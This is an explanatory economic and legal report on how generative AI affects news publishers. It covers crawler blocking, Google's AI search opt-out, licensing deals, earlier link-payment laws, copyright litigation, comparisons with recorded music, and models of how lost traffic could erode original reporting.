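Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, measured how visits changed when news sites used robots.txt to block AI crawlers. Their main sample is 30 large sites, including CNN, the BBC, ESPN and the *New York Times*. About 75% blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. Fewer than 10% of the leading retail sites blocked AI crawlers.

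The sites began blocking in different weeks, so the researchers could compare changes in visits between sites that had just started blocking and sites that had not yet started or never did. The comparison ends before May 2024, when AI Overviews began to affect traffic. The table gives the results for the six weeks after a site started blocking, converted to percentages.

| Data | What it records | Estimated change in visits | Range of uncertainty |
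|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated visits worldwide | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits, aiming to leave out automated ones | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Desktop browsing by American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Only Comscore's figures exclude automated visits, which a site that blocks crawlers might lose without losing any readers. The Comscore estimate is close to the other two, but too imprecise to rule out no loss. Zhao and Berman applied two further methods to the same data. One again gave a loss of about 6%, this time clearly different from zero, and the other gave about 2%. A December 2025 draft put the losses much higher, at 23% of all traffic and 14% of visits by people. The 2026 version is the one to use, but a change of that size suggests that the result is sensitive to the researchers' choices.

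They checked the obvious alternative explanations for the losses. Falling traffic did not predict which sites would block next. When they assigned made-up blocking dates to the sites, the losses largely disappeared. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around the time they blocked.

The loss was clearest among the 50 largest publishers. For those ranked from 101 to 500, the estimate was slightly positive and very uncertain. Among the main sites, the loss was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

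Zhao and Berman think blocked publishers lost visits mainly because chatbots mentioned them less, so fewer people thought of going to their sites. This seems unlikely to explain a 7% loss within six weeks. In 2023, relatively few people used chatbots for news, and chatbots sent publishers very little traffic. The chatbots also answered mostly from training data, which a new block does not remove. The study is reasonable evidence that blocking did not bring readers back, but weaker evidence that it drove them away.

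Zhao and Berman also examined how publishers changed their pages after ChatGPT appeared, using the 100 largest retail sites for comparison. Interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, grew 68% more on news pages, and advertising and tracking components grew 50% more. The page elements that hold articles fell by 31%, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Zhao and Berman describe a move towards richer content that language models can't easily copy. But images and video did not clearly grow faster than on retail sites, and more forms and advertising scripts don't necessarily improve the journalism.

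Any hiring cuts did not fall mainly on newsrooms. Job advertisements for writers and editors fell more slowly than those for other roles, so their share of all advertisements rose. These figures count advertisements rather than jobs, and they don't cover later layoffs such as the *Washington Post*'s.

### Refusing AI answers without leaving Google

Google posed a harder problem than OpenAI because publishers wanted its search traffic. A site could use Google-Extended, a separate robots.txt setting, to keep its articles out of the training of Google's Gemini models. It could also limit the extracts Google showed from its articles, but its ordinary search results would lose their extracts too. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* notes that this limit also applied to AI Overviews. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, complained about this trade-off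 when it sued Google in September 2025. It said that overviews appeared on about 20% of the Google results pages that linked to its sites, and its income from shopping links had fallen by more than a third since the end of 2024.

On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews without losing their ranking in ordinary search (Stan, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, 2026). The order also covers AI Mode and the Discover feed, and it requires clear links to the publishers that Google's answers draw on (CBINEWS, *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项*, 2026). Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027.

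Google started testing a switch with a few British sites that lets them opt out of its AI search features, and said it would offer the switch worldwide. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reports that sites that opt out get no traffic from those features, but that Google says their ordinary ranking won't suffer. The switch doesn't affect training, according to PPC Land, so a publisher that wants to opt out of both AI search and training has to use Google-Extended as well.

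The CMA expects the order to strengthen publishers in negotiations with Google, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026). The gain is doubtful for a publisher acting alone. If one publisher opts out, Google can still write the overview from other pages and place it above that publisher's link. The publisher loses its citation and has no reason to expect to regain the clicks that overviews took away in the Agarwal and Sen experiment. When testing began, Google also did not supply the click data publishers would need to judge this trade-off, according to Southern's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (2026).

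The European Commission opened its own competition investigation in 2025. According to CBINEWS, it concerns whether publishers can refuse to have their content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Google's use of YouTube creators' videos for training. The new switch may help Google answer the first complaint.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a broader opt-out, a common signal that publishers can use to refuse AI training. At present a publisher must name each company's crawler in robots.txt and keep adding new ones. Under the proposal, a single entry naming the purpose would apply to every participating company, and the publisher could exempt parts of its site, such as press releases. Microsoft will honour the signal from 1 February 2027 and Google plans to do so early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no exact date, according to Rijo (2026),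 in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

The signal saves publishers work but gives them little new power over how their news is used. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the signal has no equivalent for search, even though Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market. At Google, it will also keep a site out of the Gemini chatbot's answers that cite web pages, but publishers need the separate switch for AI Overviews. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that the signal isn't an official internet standard and that publishers would depend on companies choosing to honour it. Europe is a partial exception, because companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to respect machine-readable preferences.

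### What AI companies pay

Publishers and AI companies rarely disclose the terms of their deals, so most known sums come from press reports. The figures below come from Press Gazette's list, except for the Perplexity fund, which comes from Columbia Journalism Review.

| Deal | How the publisher earns money | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | Licence | More than $250 million over five years |
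| Meta and News Corp | Licence | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Amazon and the New York Times | Licence | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| OpenAI's offers to news publishers, 2024 | Licence | $1 million to $5 million a year |
| ProRata and its partners | Share of revenue | Half the revenue from each answer |
| Perplexity's Comet Plus | Share of a fund, according to use | $42.5 million for all publishers |
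| Amazon and Reach | Payment for use | Not disclosed |

Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. That is $5 million to $6.25 million a quarter, or 0.7% to 0.8% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, the company spent $3.8 million on its lawsuits over generative AI, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026). A digital subscriber brought in $9.93 every 28 days, or about $129 a year. Amazon's annual fee equals the annual revenue from 155,000 to 195,000 digital subscribers, less than half the number the company added that quarter.

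A flat fee is predictable and suits a publisher with a large archive, but it stays the same if the AI company's audience doubles. Revenue-sharing payments rise and fall with the audience, so they are small while a service is small. ProRata, which builds AI search boxes for publishers' own sites, estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher and divides half of the advertising income accordingly. If an answer earns two cents and a paper supplied 30% of the answer, the paper gets 0.3 cents.

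Publishers can also charge for crawling. When a crawler requests a page, the publisher's server replies with a price, and the crawler either pays or leaves without the text. The internet company Cloudflare offers such a system. One payment may cover many uses if the buyer can keep the copy. If a crawler pays one cent for an article and the chatbot uses the stored copy in 5,000 answers, the publisher earns one cent, whereas a fee of a tenth of a cent per answer would bring in $5. Microsoft's marketplace for publishers and Amazon's deal with Reach, which owns the British newspapers the *Mirror* and the *Express*, both pay according to use.

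Some deals fund a specific project or pay partly in services. OpenAI's money helped the news company Axios open four local newsrooms, and several publishers get access to AI tools as part of their agreements. Google's first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, apparently include cash, but Google does not call them licences.

### Who is left out

Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who has studied these deals, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signs a handful more. This makes sense for the AI companies because a big publisher covers most of the important national stories, and signing it removes a potential plaintiff. The tenth-largest paper adds little that an AI company can't find elsewhere, and negotiating with it costs about as much as negotiating with the largest.

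Licences may widen the gap between the largest publishers and everyone else. A regional paper may be the only source on its council, but few people ask AI tools about that council, so a licence that pays by use would earn the paper little. Even well-known publishers do not always earn much. Future, which owns *Tom's Guide* and many other magazines and websites, said its OpenAI deal was "not financially material".

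Smaller publishers are trying to license their work collectively. The RSL Collective wants to offer AI companies a single licence covering about 1,500 media organisations, including the Guardian and the Associated Press, but the licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute reported on it. In Denmark, almost the whole news industry negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the extracts in their results, though it still disputes the price with Google. It has not yet persuaded OpenAI to pay, and in February 2026 it announced a lawsuit.

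ProRata has made the most progress with smaller titles, with agreements covering almost 1,500 publications. What they earn from these agreements depends on advertising in ProRata's search boxes, which only about 150 of them have installed.

### Earlier attempts to charge for links

Four countries tried to make platforms pay for news before or as AI answers became common. The results differed mostly because of what each platform could switch off without much harm to its business.

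| Country and law | What the platforms paid | What they withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013: right to charge for extracts | Nothing from Google under this law | Longer extracts and pictures, for publishers that refused to let Google use them free |
| Spain, 2014: compulsory fee | Nothing from Google | The Spanish edition of Google News, until 2022 |
| Australia, 2021: bargaining code | More than A$200 million a year at first, from Google and Facebook | News on Facebook, for about a week |
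| Canada, 2023: Online News Act | C$100 million a year from Google | News on Facebook and Instagram |

Most German publishers let Google use their extracts for free after it shortened them. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that the German law was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission in advance. Under a later law, Google agreed in 2023 to pay €3.2 million a year for the time being to Corint Media, which represents many German publishers and had asked for €420 million.

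Spain's compulsory fee led Google to close Google News there, and publishers lost the visits it had brought. Google reopened the service after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually.

Australia did much better by leaving the details to private negotiation, with an arbitrator to set the price if talks failed. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine, which would have meant giving up a whole national market, but it signed deals instead. Rod Sims, who led Australia's competition regulator at the time, put the total from Google and Facebook at more than A$200 million a year. Most went to large groups such as News Corp and Nine. The public broadcaster ABC used some of its share to hire more than 50 regional journalists. Facebook refused to pay SBS, another public broadcaster. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it would not renew its Australian deals, and its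 payments began to run out.

Canada's law spreads Google's money more widely. A collective distributes it mainly according to how much journalists work at each outlet, with 30% reserved for private broadcasters and 7% for the public broadcaster.

Platforms paid when they wanted to keep a service that needed news links, and left when they could do without news. Google earned nothing directly from Google News in Spain, and people open Instagram mainly for reasons other than news. An AI company is somewhere in between, because its assistant would be noticeably worse if it couldn't answer questions about current events, but it can answer most of them without any particular publisher. A law that lets publishers bargain together would address their weak position, unless the company would rather stop answering news questions in that country.

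### What American courts have decided

In the United States, an AI company that copies articles without permission usually relies on fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. Lost readers and lost licence fees fall under the last factor.

The clearest appeal ruling favours the owners of copied text. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the legal research company ROSS Intelligence could not claim fair use when it trained a search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court cases. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). Because ROSS competed directly with Westlaw, the case is a good precedent against a company that builds a substitute for what it copied, but it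 leaves open whether a general chatbot is such a substitute.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in cases about books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence that its model harmed their sales, but he warned that copying books to train AI would often be illegal. Both judges rejected the argument that authors are entitled to fees simply because companies might have paid to train on their work.

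Anthropic won the other case on training but still agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It is a poor guide to what a newspaper might receive, because it covered pirated copies, whereas AI companies have mostly taken news from publishers' own websites.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Courts have since combined its case with those of other publishers and authors, and it was still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026). OpenAI has argued that the *Times* obtained near-copies of its articles only by using deceptive prompts.

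Newer suits concern retrieval more than training. CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* have sued Perplexity, and 14 publishers have sued the AI company Cohere over, among other things, summaries that replace their articles. The publishers won an early ruling against Cohere, so that case can continue. Market harm may be easier to show in retrieval cases, because the answer appears while the article is still news. But a reader may be satisfied by the facts alone, and Perplexity replied to CNN, "You can't copyright facts." Publishers need to show that an answer copies their wording or structure, not just that it reduced visits to their sites.

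Courts elsewhere have not settled the question either. Press Gazette reports that a German music rights society won a case against OpenAI, which some consider helpful to journalists. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, dropped its claim about training during the trial, and lost most of its other claims.

### Can a licence replace a reader?

The case for licences is that a publisher can earn money from people who never visit its site. If AI answers become the normal way to look things up, being paid for each answer is better than relying on clicks that won't come. News agencies such as the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse have always sold their reports to other companies, so for them an AI company is another customer. Deals can also bring in readers. *Le Monde* negotiated links in Perplexity's answers, partly to reach a new generation.

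A licence fee covers less of the loss for a publisher that depends on subscriptions. The hypothetical newspaper described earlier, with 467,000 subscribers, lost 1.6 million search visits a month. If each visit had brought in two cents from advertising, the loss is $384,000 a year. Fewer sign-ups also eventually leave the newspaper with about 27,000 fewer subscribers, who would each have paid $100 a year, for a further loss of $2.7 million a year. If an AI company paid $1 million a year, the fee would cover the whole loss in the first year, when few of those subscribers have gone, but only about a third of it in the long run.

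The licence may lead some readers to cancel, because an assistant that can draw on a paper's subscriber-only stories is a better substitute for the paper. The New York Times would lose more than Amazon's fee brings in if the deal caused more than about 1.5% of its digital subscribers to leave. No published figures show whether any have left because of the deal, and its links may have brought in new subscribers. A publisher can reduce the risk by licensing only its archive or short extracts, but then the buyer has less reason to pay well.

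A licence fee also doesn't give the publisher a reader's email address or the chance to show that reader a subscription offer or another story, as a visit does. Subscribers decide separately whether to renew, but a licence depends on one company's decision, as Australian publishers learned when Meta stopped renewing its deals. A publisher with many subscribers can refuse a poor offer, but one that has let its readers go while the licence money was coming in would find that much harder.

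## Cheaper content and the return on original work

Generative AI changes the supply of news as well as the demand for it. It makes text, sound and pictures cheaper to produce, and it shortens the time an original story earns money before others reuse it. The best evidence on reuse comes from French news sites and concerns readership, not subscriptions. Evidence on payment comes from the recorded music industry, which lost much of its income to free copies and later rebuilt it with subscriptions.

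### Why AI saves a rewriter more than a reporter

Suppose a newspaper spends $4,000 on finding out that a hospital's wards are unsafe, and $1,000 on writing, editing and illustrating the story. If AI halves the $1,000, the total falls from $5,000 to $4,500, a saving of 10%. A site that rewrites the finished story might have paid someone $50 to do it. If AI does the job for 50 cents, that site saves 99%. AI can also make some of the reporting cheaper, by transcribing interviews or searching documents, but it helps less when a reporter has to sit through a hearing or win a nurse's trust.

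Faster reuse then gives the newspaper less time to recover its $4,500 cost. Suppose the story earns $1,000 an hour while no other site has it, and $100 an hour for ten hours after that. With a four-hour head start, it earns $5,000, for a profit of $500. With a one-hour head start, it earns $2,000 and loses $2,500. Faster copying therefore reduces revenue by $3,000, six times the $500 that AI saved in production.

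### How quickly French news sites copied one another

In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) measured this kind of reuse before chatbots existed. They collected 2.5 million documents that the main French newspapers, broadcasters, online outlets and news agencies published online in 2013. One program grouped the articles into about 25,000 events with at least ten articles each. Another searched each article for passages of 100 characters or more that matched an earlier article about the same event.

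A second outlet covered the event after 169 minutes on average, but half the time it took less than 22 minutes, and a quarter of the time about four minutes or less. News agencies account for some of this speed, because their customers receive the text directly and some sites post it automatically.

Only 32.6% of the text in these articles was original. (Calzada and Gil's figure of about half, mentioned above, apparently comes from an earlier version of the study.) Much of the copying was legitimate, since outlets pay agencies for the right to reprint their reports. Excluding agency text, the average article still took about 16% of its content from competitors, and only 3.4% of articles named the competitor they had copied. The program could not detect rewording, so it missed some reuse.

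In 84.5% of the events, the information was already public, as with a government announcement or a football match. Only 1.3% began with an investigation. Copying therefore threatens a small part of the news, but that part is expensive to produce.

### Readers still favoured the original

Cagé and colleagues then compared articles about the same event, allowing for differences between outlets and dates. An article with 50 percentage points more original text received about 40% more shares on Facebook and 17% more activity on Twitter. They had no readership figures for individual articles, so they estimated them from the relationship between shares and views at *Le Monde* in 2017. The more original article had an estimated 45% more readers. Original text made up a third of what the sites published but between 45% and 61% of what people read.

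The link with originality may partly reflect quality, since a reporter who finds new facts may also write a better story. The effect on whole sites was also small, with 2.5% more visitors on days when an outlet's articles were 50 percentage points more original. In the published version, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019) still warn that copying may be "a severe threat to the commercial viability of the news media".

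The study cannot show whether originality sells subscriptions, because few French news sites charged readers in 2013. The main exception was Mediapart, an online outlet that copied almost nothing and broke some of the country's biggest political scandals. Its example suggests that exclusive reporting can support a subscription business, but it is only one outlet.

### When the copier is an AI answer

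To explain why some readers seek out the original, Cagé and colleagues use a small model. A reader's usual site has only a copy of a story, and another site has the original. The reader switches if the part missing from the copy is worth more than the comfort of staying. The share who switch is:

share who read the original = 1 − u / (2v × (1 − q))

Here u is the value of staying with the usual site, v is the average value readers place on the original, and q is the fraction of that value the copy provides. Suppose v is 1 and u is 0.4. If the copy provides 25% of the original's value, 73% of readers switch to the original. At 60%, half of them switch, and at 80%, none do.

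An AI answer probably raises q. When competitors copied French articles, they reproduced only 24% of the text on average, though it may have been the best part. An AI system can combine several reports and answer follow-up questions, so its version may be more useful to some readers than any single article. An AI answer may also raise u, because the reader has to leave the conversation to open the article. An AI system also works faster than a rival newsroom, since no editor has to notice the story and assign someone to rewrite it.

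AI Overviews credit their sources more often than French news sites did, but people rarely click the citations, so better credit has not brought readers back. An original story keeps more of its advantage when its value lies in documents, photographs or detail that a summary leaves out.

### How recorded music lost its buyers and gained subscribers

Recorded music was taking in more than $20 billion a year worldwide when file sharing spread at the end of the 1990s and made nearly perfect copies available for free. Revenue fell to $13.1 billion in 2014 (Music Business Worldwide, *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI’s Global Music Report 2026*, 2026), then rose to $31.7 billion by 2025 (Music Business Worldwide, *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY*, 2026). But prices have nearly doubled since the late 1990s, so in real terms the industry is still smaller than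 before file sharing.

The table divides the 2025 total using IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), published by the record companies' trade body.

| Source of revenue | 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming | $22.1 billion | +7.7% |
| CDs, vinyl and other physical formats | $5.3 billion | +8.0% |
| Broadcasting and public performance | $2.9 billion | +0.3% |
| Downloads and other digital | $0.8 billion | −5.0% |
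| Use in films, games and advertising | $0.6 billion | −2.0% |

Streaming has largely replaced buying music. In 2014, CDs were the main source of income and Spotify had 15 million subscribers, according to *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Ten years later, Spotify had 263 million subscribers, and download revenue has now fallen for 13 years in a row. Total revenue more than doubled, so streaming must have brought in far more than it took from sales. These figures do not show how many subscribers used to pirate music and how many used to buy it.

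Some of the recovery reached musicians. IFPI reports that artists' share of revenue at the three biggest record companies rose from 31% in 2016 to 35.5% in 2024. These figures cover only artists on those companies' labels.

News publishers would find this recovery hard to repeat. A single music subscription gives access to nearly all popular recordings, so it can be more convenient than piracy, but a news reader who wants five papers usually needs five subscriptions. Publishers could sell one subscription that covers all their papers, but the largest have little reason to join. Subscription streaming brought in 52.4% of music revenue, or about $20 a year from each of its 837 million users, while The New York Times alone gets about $129 a year per digital subscriber.

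Music also keeps its value longer than news. People replay a favourite song for years, whereas yesterday's traffic report is worth almost nothing. A free summary of a news story may tell readers all they wanted to know, but a description of a song does not replace the recording. Record companies could sue over unlicensed copies, but publishers have no such claim over facts.

### AI-made music on Deezer

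AI-generated songs have now created a supply problem in music too. The French streaming service Deezer has tracked fully AI-generated songs since January 2025. The table combines its figures from Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*, Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

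| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 30,000 | 28% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | Almost 75,000 | 44% | 1% to 3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1% to 3% |

Uploads matter much less to musicians than streams do. WIPO explains that a streaming service pays royalties from a limited pool, so money paid for fraudulent streams leaves less for everyone else. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

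payout = pool × share of streams

Suppose the pool is $100 million and human artists would receive all of it without AI music. If AI tracks account for 3% of streams and Deezer pays for them all, human artists get $97 million. They lose $3 million even if people play the AI tracks on top of their usual music, because the extra listening does not enlarge the pool.

Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, such as those from bots. Up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025. If the same share applies now, removing them leaves 0.45 AI streams for every 97 human streams, and human artists get about $99.5 million of a $100 million pool. If AI tracks account for 1% of all streams rather than 3%, human artists lose about $150,000. An artist who would have earned $10,000 therefore loses between $15 and $46, compared with as much as $300 if Deezer paid for every stream.

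Wendel also cites a forecast by CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. If the whole loss came through a shared royalty pool, AI tracks would need to make up about a quarter of royalty-earning streams. Their share on Deezer is far below that, though the forecast is not limited to streaming.

Deezer helps keep the share low by labeling AI tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations, so a service without these rules might have more AI listening. Listeners are unlikely to notice the difference. In a test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people could not tell which was which. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users don't think they have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data show that 57% of people do.

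### AI-written news and newsroom jobs

A newspaper's subscribers pay it directly, rather than into a pool shared with other publishers. If a thousand AI-written news sites opened, they would not automatically reduce what an existing subscriber pays. They could still take advertising and places in search results, which would make it harder for the paper to find new subscribers.

The shared-pool formula applies to some AI deals that publishers have signed. If AI-written sites could join Perplexity's $42.5 million fund and accounted for 10% of use, the other publishers would lose $4.25 million, even if Perplexity used their articles as often as before.

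False news is a separate danger, because a site that invents its stories saves the cost of reporting. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, cite AI-generated news sites as one sign that false content is becoming cheaper. In their model, publishers produce only true stories if two fractions add up to more than 1: the share of readers who can recognise a falsehood, and the cost of a false story relative to a true one. If 70% of readers can recognise falsehoods and a false story costs 40% as much as a true one, publishers produce no false stories. With the values the economists chose for their charts, about 40% of new content is false if AI lowers the cost of a false story to 25% of the cost of a true one.

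This result is extreme because publishers in the model lose no reputation when they lie. The number of AI-written sites would also be a poor measure of their harm, as Deezer's figures show for music. Their readership matters more, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet do not estimate it.

Recent newsroom changes do not show that AI generally saves publishers money. *The New York Times* spent more on journalism in 2025, while the *Washington Post* made deep staff cuts in early 2026. The *Post*'s total cost per story had doubled in five years as costs rose and output fell. That figure includes costs outside the newsroom, and most of the period came before AI tools were widely used, but any savings from AI were too small to reverse the trend. Zhao and Berman's hiring data also show no sign that publishers cut writers and editors first.

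### From fewer visits to worse answers

The economic fear is that AI answers will satisfy readers who would otherwise have visited a publisher, so original reporting will earn less and publishers will produce less of it. AI systems would then have less new material to draw on, and their answers would become worse or out of date. Stiglitz and Ventura Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity’s Knowledge*, argue that the older system of newspapers, books and experts was slow and unequal, but that its incentives sustained the production of knowledge.

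Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports the first step, at least for clicks. For the next step, the studies of Craigslist and television show that newspapers cut reporting when they lose advertising. Most of the evidence that AI has this effect comes from sites with unpaid contributors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, after ChatGPT appeared, and weaker evidence of less editing on Wikipedia. Because newspapers pay their reporters, these studies are weak evidence of how a newspaper would respond. The last step, that less reporting will make answers worse, remains a prediction.

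Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet turn the argument into a formal model. Society has a stock of true information, part of which goes out of date in each period while publishers add to it:

change in stock = new reporting − outdated information

Publishers earn money when people spend time on their sites. If AI and other platforms take a share a of that time, publishers keep 1 − a. With the values used for the economists' charts, the amount of new reporting is:

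new reporting = (1 − a) × value of new information / cost of producing it

The value and cost of new reporting both depend on how much knowledge already exists. The return is highest at an intermediate level, because reporting is too expensive for what it is worth when very little is known, and people gain little from more of it when a great deal is known.

The table shows the long-run stock when 75% of information goes out of date in each period, as in the charts. The units are arbitrary, and each case starts from a large stock.

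| Share of time taken by AI and platforms | Long-run stock of information |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 |
| 40% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 51% | 0 |

The stock declines gradually at first and then collapses. Below a certain level, publishers cannot produce enough to replace what goes out of date, so each period leaves them with less to build on. A temporary shock can push the stock below that level, and the stock does not recover when the shock ends. The turning point of about 50% follows from values chosen to draw a chart, so it is not a forecast for real newspapers.

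Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect errors in AI answers to slow this process for now, because people still need to check the sources. More accurate AI would remove that protection, so giving readers better answers today could leave them with less information later.

### How far the model applies to paid news

In the model, publishers have no subscriptions and earn only from visits, so every lost visit means lost income. But a subscriber pays the same whether they visit twice a week or ten times. The model therefore fits a free site better than a paid newspaper, at least until the subscriber cancels.

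It also assumes that every publisher produces different information. In France two-thirds of the text was copied, so a country could lose many articles without losing many facts, but only if publishers cut the copies first. They may cut original reporting first instead, since copying is the cheapest part of their work.

In *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms”*, the economist Wei Li (2025) praises the framework but notes that it does not identify when the gain from better access to information outweighs the loss of visits. The model is not fitted to real data, so the size of the effect is unknown. Li also asks how far the argument extends beyond news, since patents, grants and licences support other kinds of research.

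Licensing could interrupt the feedback. Suppose AI takes 60% of people's time, which leads to collapse in the illustration, but AI companies pay publishers a quarter of what the lost visits would have earned. Publishers then keep 55% of the original income instead of 40%, and the long-run stock is about 4.5. But the payment has to grow with the amount of reporting, because a flat fee for an archive raises a publisher's profit without making the next investigation more worthwhile. Sadeddine and colleagues suggest payment for each use, as in music, but point out that identifying which page contributed to an AI answer is much harder than identifying which song someone played.

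Self-interest might also lead AI companies to protect the publishers they rely on. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a monopolist would limit how much it took from publishers because it would need their reporting later. Competing companies have less reason to hold back, since each would be paying for reporting that its rivals could also use.

Governments could pay for reporting instead. A subsidy based on journalists' working hours, like the formula Canada uses to distribute Google's money, rewards a publisher for employing reporters whether or not anyone visits its site. But it does not reward the publisher for choosing stories readers need, and it makes newsrooms depend on rules a government can change.

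Cheaper reporting would help too, but the saving has to be large. In the illustration, halving the cost of reporting offsets a rise in AI's share of time from 20% to 60%, while the 10% saving in the hospital example offsets a rise only to 28%. Faster sharing of information also reduces the value of being first, which could cancel part of the gain.

Readers may value trusted news sources more as unreliable text becomes common. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite field evidence from Campante and colleagues (2025) that concern about AI-generated misinformation lowers trust in news overall but increases demand for the most trusted outlets. Such a shift would help established newspapers more than new or little-known ones, which have had less chance to earn readers' trust. It would also give publishers a reason to keep paying for checks and corrections that an AI answer can only partly copy.
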